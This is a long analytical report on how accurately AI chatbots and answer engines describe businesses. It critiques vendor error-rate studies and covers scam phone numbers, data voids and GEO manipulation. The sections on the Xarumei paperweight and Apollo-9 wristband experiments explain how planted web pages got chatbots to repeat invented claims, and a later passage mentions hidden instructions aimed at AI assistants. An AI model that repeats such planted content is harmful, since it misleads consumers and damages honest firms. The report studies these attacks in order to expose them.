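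Counting the businesses with any error, rather than the share of wrong answers, can make the same kind of result sound alarming. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests*, the vendor Searchable found that AI systems had described 93 percent of 165 London businesses inaccurately. Searchable ran more than 13,000 tests, or about 79 per business. If 3.3 percent of tests went wrong at random, 93 percent of the businesses would get at least one false answer. In Searchable's study of shops, the share of businesses affected is also much higher than the share of wrong answers. Retail Focus' *Nearly two-thirds of UK high street retailers suffer from AI chatbot inaccuracies* gives error rates of 4 percent of answers for ChatGPT, 5 percent for Gemini and 10 percent for Perplexity. The share of businesses with any error is a fair measure of how many firms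 have something to fix, but a poor measure of the risk to a customer who asks one question.

Three kinds of error made up more than half of the roughly 790 inaccurate responses about Seer Interactive. Engines referred to its closed San Diego office 223 times, listed services it doesn't sell, such as reputation management, 109 times, and got its headcount wrong 85 times. Seer counted the extra services as errors even though they were flattering and might have brought in enquiries.

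### Who supplied the answers and who marked them

Seer wrote the reference answers itself. This hardly matters for an office address, which anybody can check. But Seer defines an accurate response as one that supports "the desired brand attribute", and its attributes include positioning and values. It listed "general digital agency" as an inaccuracy because it prefers to call itself an analytics-first consultancy, though both descriptions could be true.

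The turnover claim is harder to judge. One old review is weak evidence that account managers leave often. Seer calls the claim a misconception and points to dozens of positive reviews, but clients can be happy even if turnover is high. Staff records would settle the question, and Seer published none. Its advice for countering such stories is to "flood the zone with better signals", which would work just as well against a true complaint. None of its recommended fixes involves telling an AI company about the error.

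Seer doesn't say whether people or software marked the 28,123 responses, or how often the marking was wrong. If the marker wrongly failed just 1 percent of the accurate responses, those mistakes would account for about 0.7 points, or a quarter, of the 2.8 percent error rate. The marking rules can also miss errors. A long answer that correctly gives Philadelphia as the headquarters counts as accurate for that attribute, even if it says something false about something else.

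Seer is also an easy case. It has more than 200 staff and has invested heavily in AI visibility, and its own website supplied over 35 percent of all citations in the answers. In Żatuchin's main dataset, 17.6 percent of citations went to brand-associated sites, and in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, only 2.9 percent went to the tracked brand's own domain. The three datasets used different questions and classifications, but the differences make sense because Seer asked mostly about itself, while most of Ranqo's prompts didn't name the brand. The low error rate therefore applies to a well-documented firm whose own website was a major source, and errors could be much more common for a less prominent firm.

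### What the 36 percent of wrong phone numbers counts

Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* tested seven AI systems with 178 questions about companies' phone numbers, after a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had given a scam number for Chase Bank. The systems supplied a number 91 percent of the time, and Seer compared those numbers with three references.

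- 27 percent matched the company's Google Business Profile, the listing that appears in Google Search and Maps.
- 64 percent appeared on one of the customer-service pages that Seer had compiled for the company.
- 93 percent appeared on the page the AI system cited, in cases where it cited one.

The headline's 36 percent is the share of phone numbers that were missing from the customer-service pages. It does not measure how many were scams or dead lines, and Seer does not say that it called any of them. A number missing from those pages may still reach the company. The InterContinental hotel group, for instance, has several numbers in different places, and Seer accepts that they may all be valid. If Seer had checked against Google's listings instead, the headline figure would have been 73 percent.

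Seer also reports an overall match rate of 64 percent, although the least accurate system, ChatGPT, matched 68 percent of the time and the most accurate, Gemini, 89 percent. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate for every system, so the figures must rest on different counts. Seer doesn't explain the difference.

The 93 percent figure is more informative than the headline because it suggests that the systems rarely invented numbers and mostly copied them from web pages. Of the pages they cited, 59 percent belonged to third parties, most often the customer-service directory GetHuman. Some of these sites let users add or edit information, so a scammer may be able to post a number there.

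A wrong phone number can do far more harm than a wrong founding year. People have learned to distrust strangers who call claiming to be from their bank, but someone who asks a chatbot for the bank's number and calls it has every reason to think they have reached the bank, and expects to give account details. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a person who called a supposed support line for Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service that offers support only by chat. The person who answered asked the caller to share their screen and accept a payment request.

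Similar cases continued through 2026. In September, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported that chatbots and AI search were sending consumers to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. A month later, Couch-Friedman's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) described travellers who had lost thousands of dollars this way. These reports don't show how common the fraud is. The impersonated company never receives the call, so it may not learn of the false number until a victim complains.

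### Tests of facts about local businesses

Ranqo's figures show that AI engines seldom mention small firms, but the engines can still make errors when a user asks for a firm by name. For *Does ChatGPT hallucinate local businesses?*, Insites asked ChatGPT and Perplexity directly about 10,000 local businesses in the United States. Each identified more than 93 percent of them, but all the details matched the Google Business Profile for only 56 percent of ChatGPT's results and 48 percent of Perplexity's. Phone numbers were the most common mismatch, at 30 percent for ChatGPT and 39 percent for Perplexity.

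Insites sells AI audits, and it acknowledges that some of the Google listings it checks against are out of date and that some businesses use separate numbers to track where calls come from. The true error rate is therefore probably lower than it reported. Still, a Google listing is a better reference for a plumber with one phone number than for a bank with dozens. Another vendor, WebMax Canada, announced much better results in a press release, with the three systems it reported on getting 97 to 100 percent of the facts they gave right. But its test had only 64 pairings of a business with a platform, and it scored each fact separately, while Insites required every detail to match. If errors were independent, a system that got each of five details right 90 percent of the time would get all five right for only 59 percent of businesses.

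Ibrahim and Zaki, at New York University Abu Dhabi, have nothing to sell and used better references. In August 2026, they asked models to recommend doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisers in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, and looked up each recommended name in the official register for that city. They ran the same 2,010 prompts on GPT-5.6 Terra with and without web search.

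| Recommended provider | Found in the register, search off | Found in the register, search on |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11% | 64% |
| Nursing homes | 33% | 71% |
| Hospitals | 48% | 53% |
| Financial advisers | 44% | 52% |

Some of the remaining recommendations are real, because a provider in a suburb or under a new name counted as missing. The researchers also dropped names that matched several entries. The same matching rules applied to both columns, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either column alone. For doctors and nursing homes, search clearly replaced many false names with real ones.

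Without search, the false names were hard to spot, because 46 percent of the doctors who didn't match shared a name with a real clinician in another city. Even a match could be a coincidence. For an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, 4 percent of the recommended doctors matched. Every prompt had asked for primary care, but only 11.4 percent of these matches were primary-care doctors, close to their 13.5 percent share of the whole register. The model had apparently produced common American names, some of which happened to belong to doctors in the right city.

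Checking the registers also revealed a problem that no client would report. Without search, 18.3 percent of the recommended advisory firms found in the registers had disclosed misconduct or other legal trouble to the regulator, against 5.1 percent of all registered firms. With search, the share fell to 1.7 percent. Ibrahim and Zaki suspect that, without search, the model recommended firms that had received a lot of coverage, some of it about their misconduct.

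The whole run with search cost $163. An inspector can therefore use a public register, where one is available, to check whether thousands of recommended providers exist without asking any of them for a reference answer. A register won't show opening hours, prices or how long Marlpit guarantees its batteries. The study also tested one proprietary model through an API, and covered recommendations, not descriptions of businesses the user had named.

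### What no client pays to check

A business that has closed has no marketing staff to check what AI systems say about it. For its *LLM Local Search Benchmark*, the business-data vendor VOYGR asked four models, in seven configurations with and without search, to help book a table at Proper, a restaurant in Buenos Aires that had closed permanently. All seven configurations gave booking advice. Models can also miss major changes at large companies, even though these companies leave more of a record. *DelistBench* (2026) tested whether models knew that companies had left the stock exchange, which can happen through a takeover as well as a failure. Web access raised GPT-5.6 Luna's overall accuracy from 82 to 94 percent, but the model still missed 17 percent of the companies that had left.

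Criminals can use the name of a defunct retailer because nobody is defending it. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that the company Podqi tested chatbots with questions about 151 brands. Risky sites, including some that posed as defunct retailers, appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Only 9 percent of the answers that showed a risky site included a warning against it. Smaller brands, which are also less likely to pay for tracking, seemed to fare worst.

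Most private people have no tracker either. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses, because Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his personal number. He had no commercial reason to audit what chatbots said about those pharmacies, and found out only because strangers contacted him.

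Small languages get little attention because covering another language means running the whole set of prompts again, for fewer potential customers. Żatuchin included Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian, but only to count sources. Academic tests of accuracy also tend to favour widely spoken languages. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions based on news from BBC services for North America, French-speaking Africa and audiences in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The best systems got over 90 percent right when the questions were multiple choice, but did 11 to 13 percent worse when they had to answer without options to choose from.

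An outsider may be unable to check answers about obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, moving from well-known subjects to less familiar ones, and checked 20,092 claims against Wikipedia and other web sources. As the subjects grew more obscure, the share of claims it could confirm fell from 94 to 56 percent, while the share it could show to be false stayed below 2 percent. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the models did not make more false claims about obscure subjects, but this doesn't follow, because some of the claims it couldn't check may have been false.

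Marketing budgets don't pay for checks on general claims about health or politics, because those claims aren't about any particular company. Other organisations do some of this checking. The Open Data Institute found that language models gave unreliable answers about British public services, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. In the United States, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

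## Two invented products and the planted pages that fooled chatbots

Web search helped GPT-5.6 Terra name real doctors and nursing homes, but it also lets an answer engine pick up anything anyone has put on the web. A planted page is a page somebody publishes so that answer engines will repeat its claims. In two public demonstrations, people tested how well planted pages work, each time by inventing a product and writing about it. The marketing-software company Ahrefs published the first in December 2025, and Chinese state television broadcast the second in March 2026.

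### A paperweight maker called Xarumei

In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) describes an experiment he ran for Ahrefs, where he works. He invented a luxury paperweight maker and named it Xarumei, a word that returned no results on Google. He built its website with an AI tool in about an hour and priced a paperweight at $8,251. He had the chatbot Grok write 56 questions about the company, which he then put to eight AI products, querying Google's AI Mode by hand and the other seven through their APIs.

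Most of the questions took something false for granted. One asked which celebrity had endorsed the paperweights on X, and another asked how Xarumei was handling the backlash over a defective batch. No celebrity had endorsed them and there was no defective batch, and a good answer would have said so.

For the second round, Makosiewicz added an official FAQ to the Xarumei site. It denied several rumours, such as a takeover by another company, and declined to give sales figures. At the same time, he published three false stories on other sites, which contradicted the FAQ and each other. A blog post placed the workshop in Nova City, California, a town that doesn't exist. A Reddit post by a supposed insider placed it in Seattle. The third story, on the publishing site Medium, was presented as an investigation. It debunked the more obvious lies but added new ones, including a founder called Jennifer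 Lawson and a warehouse in Portland. Makosiewicz then repeated the same 56 questions.

| System | Before the FAQ and false stories | After |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 53 or 54 of 56 answers right | Cited the FAQ in 84% of answers and repeated false stories in under 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Often doubted that Xarumei existed | Repeated false stories in roughly 37–39% of answers |
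| Google AI Mode | Often doubted that Xarumei existed | Repeated the Medium and Reddit stories |
| Perplexity (turbo) | Failed about 40% of questions, confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi | Repeated false stories in roughly 37–39% of answers |
| Grok 4 | Some right answers, some invented craftsmen and rare stones | Repeated false founders, cities and production figures |
| Microsoft Copilot | Handled neutral questions but went along with leading ones | Blended all three stories |
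| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Said the brand didn't exist and never used its website | The same |

Gemini changed the most. In the first round, it found no evidence of the brand and suggested it might be fictional. In the second, it stated without hedging that Jennifer Lawson had founded the company in Portland and that it employed about nine people. When a question mentioned Nova City, Gemini correctly called the place fictional but then described the Portland workshop, which was also invented.

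Makosiewicz overstates his results when he calls Perplexity "fully manipulated", since most of its answers didn't repeat the planted stories. The systems still differed widely. If the percentages refer to all 56 questions, Gemini and Perplexity repeated false stories 21 or 22 times each, and neither version of ChatGPT did so more than three times. He doesn't mention repeating any question within a round, but random variation is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

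### Which conclusions survive

Roger Montti objected to most of this in Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*. He argued that Xarumei couldn't stand in for a real brand. Even a local pizza restaurant has years of reviews and listings that help a search engine identify its website. Xarumei had none, so its "official" site was just one of four unknown sites to an answer engine. Montti concluded that the test contained no truths or lies.

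That goes too far, because Xarumei doesn't exist and the statement that it employs nine people is false wherever it comes from. But Montti is right that the engines had little basis for preferring the FAQ. The result therefore applies to a new company with little written about it and tells us little about an established one like Levi's. Makosiewicz warned that one upset person with a Medium account could set back any growing brand. To test that, he would have had to spread lies about a real company, which he had good reason not to do.

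Montti also counted 49 leading questions among the 56. Real customers sometimes ask leading questions, especially after hearing a rumour, but surely not seven times out of eight, so the 37–39 percent figure doesn't measure how often customers would read a planted claim. The comparison between the two rounds is more reliable. Both rounds used the same questions, so leading questions can't explain why Gemini named Jennifer Lawson only after the Medium article appeared.

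Montti's criticism of the scoring is partly right. Claude got full marks for scepticism in the first round because it couldn't or wouldn't visit the website. An engine that treated every new company as nonexistent would get the same marks and be wrong about all the real ones. Montti is less convincing when he credits Perplexity with spotting a likely misspelling of Xiaomi. Someone who asks about a paperweight maker and reads that it makes smartphones has still received a false answer, unless the reply makes clear that it is based on a guess about the name.

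His best objection concerns the FAQ, which said that Xarumei doesn't publish unit counts, while a planted story said that the firm had made 634 units in 2023. The questions called for details, and only the false pages had any. The experiment therefore showed that detail beats a refusal to give detail, but it didn't test a detailed lie against a detailed truth. The result still puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because they often have reasons to keep their suppliers or revenue private, while a liar has no reason to hold back invented details.

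The tests still show that planted pages can change what engines say about a name nobody else has written about, and that engines exposed to the same pages can differ greatly in how often they repeat their claims. All eight engines were 2025 versions, so their ranking is probably out of date.

### The Apollo-9 wristband

Every 15 March, the Chinese state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), airs a prime-time programme about companies that cheat consumers. In 2026 one of its subjects was generative engine optimisation (GEO). For the programme, an industry insider bought software called Liqing GEO on an e-commerce site and used it to promote the Apollo-9, a health-tracking wristband he had invented. Its supposed features included quantum-entanglement sensors and a blood glucose monitor that drew no blood, according to Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*.

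City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) gives the clearest timeline. The software wrote more than a dozen promotional articles, with customer feedback and an industry rating, and posted two. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model how good the Apollo-9 was, and the model quoted the articles. Over the next three days, he posted 11 more. He then asked for health bracelet recommendations without naming any product, and two models listed the Apollo-9.

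Cheng does not separate these stages and says that two models recommended the wristband within hours. The difference matters because the answers to the second question were much harder to influence. The customer in the first case had already heard of the Apollo-9 and typed its name, while in the second the models recommended a fictitious product to someone who had only asked for a bracelet.

The demonstration shows that planted pages can fool chatbots, but not how often they do. A man who works in the industry staged it for television, and City News Service doesn't name the models or mention any failed attempts.

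One seller's general manager told CCTV's reporters that his firm had served over 200 clients in a year and could get them into the top three on any AI platform. Some providers also offer to feed AI systems false information about rival brands, according to CGTN (2026), CCTV's international arm. Three-month subscriptions on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com cost from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan, or about $520 to $4,765, according to China Media Project, citing the news site Sixth Tone. In *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, Lv reports that one provider quoted 3,600 yuan a quarter for a single keyword and promised results within seven working days.

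Nobody knows how big this trade is. Lv quotes an iiMedia Research estimate of 34.9 billion yuan (about $5.1 billion) for GEO in China in 2025, but that figure includes honest work, so it doesn't show how much companies spend on planting false claims.

### Data voids

The first Apollo-9 question worked so quickly because it was a data void, a search term or question that little or no web content covers. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids in ordinary search engines years before chatbots searched the web.

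An answer engine usually reads only some of the pages that match a query. Thousands of pages discuss Samsung's phones, so the engine will seldom read a lone planted page about them, and if it does, other pages will contradict it. The only pages about the Apollo-9 were the planted ones, and comparing them doesn't help because one person can write them all. When the question was about health bracelets, however, the planted articles had to compete with reviews of real products.

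A chatbot's written answer also hides signs that its sources are unreliable. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, point out that someone using a traditional search engine can see when the results are all odd blogs and fringe forums. In their example, a parent hears about a supplement called Ulvexa and asks a chatbot whether it is safe for a child. The chatbot may have found only a few pages, all written by the seller, and still give a confident answer with citations.

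The same researchers, at New York University Abu Dhabi, tested this on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in a study published in October 2026. They set up 56 data voids and published one page for each. Content or links from those pages appeared in 31 percent of the answers. The rate was 42.3 percent for pages on better-established websites, which implies that answers rarely used pages on the most obscure sites.

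"Appeared" includes answers that warned the user about the page, but only 26.8 percent of the answers that used or cited a planted page gave a warning. By Guerra and colleagues' figures, about 22 percent of all answers passed on planted content without one. Asking in a sceptical tone showed little or no benefit, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate one. These rates apply only to users who type the planted term. Guerra and colleagues assumed that somebody had already persuaded the user to look it up, so the share of all chatbot users who would see such a page is far smaller.

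*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), also from October, tested ten AI search platforms with a made-up concept that had never appeared on the web. Eight of them cited the researchers' posts within seven days. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that posts on topics that already had some web coverage were mostly not cited. The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor posted about it on five sites within 28 minutes, and AI search later cited the posts. This single purchase shows that the service exists at that price, but not how reliably it works.

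So a year after Xarumei, planted pages still worked on newer engines when nobody else had written about the subject. This is a particular problem for small businesses. Marlpit has a website and a few reviews, but probably nobody has written about whether its frames have ever cracked. If a rival published a page about it, that page would probably be the only source. Samsung is a much harder target, and it can also afford to watch for attacks.

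### Errors without a liar

A void can also produce false answers when nobody set out to fool an AI system. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, argues that scarce information explains more of these errors than manipulation does. The study responded to a March 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a Kremlin-linked group of websites, in 33 percent of answers, and suggested that the network was flooding the web to influence AI systems.

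In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions based on the network's claims. They asked each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, collecting 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent linked to a Pravda site. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press hadn't covered. The researchers argue that if the network had shaped the models themselves, its sites should have turned up in answers to broad questions as well.

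This is decent evidence against a general effect on the models, though 13 questions is a small sample. It is weaker evidence against deliberate seeding, because a planted page that reaches an engine through web search would probably also show up mainly on narrow questions, where it has no competition. Scarcity and seeding aren't really rival explanations, since a data void only produces a false answer once it contains a false page. The Apollo-9's inventor created the void and filled it on the same day, and the study acknowledges that people can create data voids on purpose.

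For businesses, though, the emphasis on scarcity seems right. The cinema chain's false information came from its own outdated page, and the claim of staff turnover at Seer Interactive came from one old review. Both errors could occur without anyone lying because there were too few better pages.

A void can close as more is published about the subject. The researcher Thunstrom invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and wrote papers about it, stating openly in them that they were made up. Chatbots still presented the condition as real, and a team in India cited the papers in a medical journal. According to NDTV, the chatbots' answers began to change after Thunstrom posted about the experiment. The chatbots may have found the new coverage, or their developers may have stepped in. Xarumei and the Apollo-9 are probably no longer useful as test cases either, because a search for either name now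 leads to articles about the hoax.

### What China did next

In late January, China's market regulator had already named AI-generated advertising a priority for 2026, CGTN reports. The broadcast increased the pressure. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, a note from a network of advertising lawyers, treats the programme as a policy signal because an earlier exposé of online advertising preceded several years of enforcement and a revision of the advertising law. It also argues that existing law forbids much of what the programme showed, including false advertising claims and manipulated reputations. The China Advertising Association and the social media platform Xiaohongshu began work on standards and enforcement, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026).

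ByteDance said that such systems hadn't affected its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba said that they hadn't affected the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement could be true even if planted pages had changed Qwen's answers, because a page can do that without changing the model's reasoning, as long as the model reads it. Cheng also quotes Song Xiangqing, of the Commerce Economy Association of China, who called for a white list of trusted sources. That would keep out planted pages, but it could also make new and small firms even harder to find.

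The trade carried on, and Beijing Youth Daily's June investigation, *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), found that the exposure had made it better known. Some sellers had stopped offering to influence AI answers and now offered to improve how accurately AI models recognise a brand, or to do "source management" and "cross-model monitoring". These are close to the terms legitimate auditors use. Many of the keenest customers were small or new brands that couldn't afford large advertising campaigns.

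By August, listed companies were using the same methods to influence investors. Caixin Global reported that the companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors were meeting before earnings announcements to shape what chatbots would say. The vendors record how AI systems answer the questions investors are likely to ask, then publish material that supports the client's version of the results. They will also plant damaging claims about competitors. They charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month, and guarantee that 80 to 90 percent of investors who ask an AI system about the results will see the client's version. They probably cannot check this, since only the AI companies know what investors ask and are told.

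The platforms have begun to filter content. Caixin Global mentions several layers of filtering in Tencent's Yuanbao and an experimental fact-checking feature in Alibaba's Qwen. On 17 October, DeepSeek opened a search service to outside developers and said it would screen out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI-written content. In *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, the commentator 寻空 (2026) welcomed DeepSeek's announcement but noted that the filter may not recognise every kind of manipulation. Pentzek (2026) reported in October, in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, that China also has voluntary GEO standards covering visibility metrics, contracts, pricing and manipulation.

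The Chinese state is not neutral about what chatbots say. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, describes the broadcast as part of a wider official campaign against "AI poisoning" that warns about both fake products and hostile foreign ideas. It argues that the state's own control over what Chinese models say is a more insidious form of manipulation. CCTV had no obvious reason to protect GEO vendors, and its exposé was useful to consumers, but it would be a poor judge of whether a chatbot tells the truth about the government.

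### Auditing the model or auditing the web

Suppose a tracker records that Gemini has named Jennifer Lawson as Xarumei's founder. If Medium then deleted the article behind that answer, the error would probably disappear and Gemini's accuracy score would rise, even though Google had changed nothing. New planted pages could lower the score just as easily. The score therefore depends on both what is published online about a company and how well the engine chooses among pages. The company may not care which of the two caused an error, but anyone who wants to know whether AI systems are becoming more truthful has to separate them.

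Makosiewicz put the same questions to eight products while the same four sites were online, so he could attribute the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini to the products. But this method tests the search tool and the model together. Claude, for example, never read any of the pages, so the test couldn't show how it would have judged them. To test the models alone, a researcher can give each one the same pages, as the Milan researchers did when they had four models rank five product pages. A tracker's customers have little reason to pay for that, because it wouldn't tell them what shoppers see.

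Companies also correct false AI answers by publishing on the web, and they follow the same steps as the fraud. In a typical GEO job, according to Beijing Youth Daily, the vendor asks AI systems about the client's market, finds the brand missing, publishes material about it, and asks again. If the brand now appears as intended, the vendor considers the job basically done. Marlpit would do much the same to correct the false five-year guarantee, and its tracker would show the same kind of improvement. Makosiewicz advises honest companies to publish specific claims with dates and numbers, which also made his false stories effective. The method works whether or not the claims are true. Hiding instructions to AI assistants inside web pages is easier to condemn, because companies can correct errors honestly without it.

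The truth may even be at a disadvantage. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, AI search cited posts on platforms it already favoured sooner than matching posts elsewhere. A self-hosted blog went uncited for a week even after 40 posts. An established company website should do better, as Seer's did, but if a new firm publishes its correction only on its own site, AI search could cite a lie on a popular platform instead.

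Filters face the same difficulty, because a burst of similar articles might be a fraud or a company's attempt to correct one. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, Chen and Zhu (2026), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue that repetition alone shouldn't make GEO unlawful. They would ask whether the content is true, whether the seller spread it fairly and whether readers can recognise it as promotion. On their reading, an invented ranking can break the law even if no AI system ever quotes it. Their test is sensible for a court, which can demand evidence, but a search filter has to judge millions of pages and has no reference answer for most of them.

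Taking down a false page may not stop the false claim from spreading either, because answer engines can still draw on copies and cached versions. Chen and Zhu would therefore test repeatedly over time to judge whether a correction has worked. They warn against relying on a single AI answer, since a false claim that appears only rarely could easily be absent from it.

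## Who pays the auditor, and what the client wants found

A company that pays for an audit also decides what to do about the findings, and it may not want every error fixed. Statements about a company can be true or false, and harmful or flattering, which makes four kinds. Marlpit, the made-up bicycle firm, guarantees its batteries for two years and once recalled 3,000 bicycles over battery fires. It would treat the four kinds differently.

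| Statement | Kind | What Marlpit wants |
|---|---|---|
| The battery guarantee lasts one year | Harmful error | A correction |
| The battery guarantee lasts five years | Flattering error | Nothing, or nothing soon |
| Marlpit recalled 3,000 bicycles over battery fires | Unwelcome truth | Removal, or less prominence |
| Marlpit replaced the recalled batteries free of charge | Welcome truth | More prominence |

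Shoppers want what Marlpit wants in the first row and probably the last, but the opposite in the two middle rows. Real clients do ask for help with unwelcome truths. PPC Land (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a client of the marketing firm First Page Sage that wanted to convince ChatGPT it wasn't based in China. Major news outlets had already covered the client's origins, and First Page Sage's chief executive, Evan Bailyn, admitted, "We can't fight against that."

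Suppose an audit collects 1,000 answers about Marlpit, each making one statement. Forty are errors that harm Marlpit, 40 are errors that flatter it, and 60 are true but unwelcome. The other 860 are true, and Marlpit doesn't object to them. If Marlpit disputes everything unwelcome, it files 100 complaints, but only 40 of them concern errors. The 40 flattering errors, half of the total, go unreported. Some people similarly pay firms to dispute accurate entries in their credit records.

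If the AI company removed all 100 answers, the share of false answers would fall from 8 percent to 4.4 percent (40 of 900), but shoppers would not hear about the recall. If it checked each complaint and corrected only the 40 real errors, the answers would still mention the recall and 4 percent of them would be false.

Even then, every remaining error would favour Marlpit. Before the audit, the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out, assuming they were equally persuasive. Afterwards, fewer shoppers read something false, but on average shoppers think better of Marlpit than the facts justify. This happens even if Marlpit never disputes a true statement, because it only has to keep quiet about the five-year guarantee.

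Some clients will report flattering errors. A buyer who was wrongly told that a battery has a five-year guarantee will be furious when it fails in year three, and when Seer Interactive audited answers about itself, it counted mentions of services it doesn't sell as errors. But a company has more reason to report an error that loses it sales.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Auditors depended on their clients long before chatbots existed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a large two-year experiment that tested a remedy with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm that they choose and pay. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. At a typical textile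 plant, taking and analysing all the samples would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things.

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
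- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. The median visit came ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and their audits were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors also reported that 73 percent of the plants were just under the limit, at between 75 and 100 percent of it, but back-checks found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

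The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the incentives made the difference, since the firms were the same.

Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate is much less certain, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. The reductions came mostly from water pollution and from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because an honest audit carried little risk of a severe penalty for a plant slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under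 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. They tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to show whether back-checkers and auditors would start to collude.

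### What carries over to AI audits

A similar scheme for AI answers could pay trackers from a common fund, assign them to companies at random and have someone else check a fifth of their work. Asking the questions again would be cheap. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Position*, a paper on the risks of GEO, that putting 10,000 queries to an AI model with web search costs between $73 and $325, depending on the model. Checking the answers against facts that didn't come from the client would be the expensive part.

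Back-checks would also have to allow for randomness. If the auditor finds the false five-year guarantee in 8 of 20 answers and the back-checker finds it in 5 of 20, chance could easily explain the difference. It would be better to make the auditor save every answer in full, so that the back-checker can mark the same answers again. A smaller set of new runs could then test whether the auditor had saved a fair sample.

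Marlpit's conflict of interest is different, though. A plant in Gujarat paid for an audit of its own conduct and wanted a favorable report, while Marlpit pays for an audit of what ChatGPT says and has no reason to hide ChatGPT's harmful errors. An audit that OpenAI commissioned of its own product would be closer to the Gujarat case. Bias is more likely to enter Marlpit's audit through the questions, the reference answers and the choice of which findings to report. A back-check that reused Marlpit's reference answers would miss most of that bias.

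The effect on emissions is also harder to reproduce than the effect on reporting. The auditors' findings went to a regulator that could have a plant's electricity cut off, but a tracker's go to a marketing department. A more accurate report might therefore not change the AI system.

### Selling the audit and the repair

Many vendors sell both measurements of what AI systems say about a client and services to change it. According to *The best AI visibility tools for marketing agencies*, Goodie AI combines monitoring with an "Optimization Hub" and a content writer, so clients can do both in one product. The work follows the same cycle as the Chinese GEO jobs, which is to question the AI systems, publish content and question them again. In the products that Wen and colleagues examined, a language model writes the content and the vendor places it on the sites that the engines cite most.

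A vendor that measures a client's visibility in AI answers and also sells ways to improve it has a reason to report low figures before the sale and high ones after it. The figures can mislead even if nobody cheats. Suppose a vendor asks an AI system 100 questions five times each, and Marlpit has a 40 percent chance of appearing in each answer. By chance, Marlpit will appear once or not at all on about 34 of the questions, and its average rate on those will be about 15 percent. The vendor selects those 34 for improvement, does nothing, and asks them again. The average returns to about 40 percent, and the client sees its visibility more than double. To rule this out, the vendor would have to measure the selected questions a second time before starting work, or leave some of them alone for comparison.

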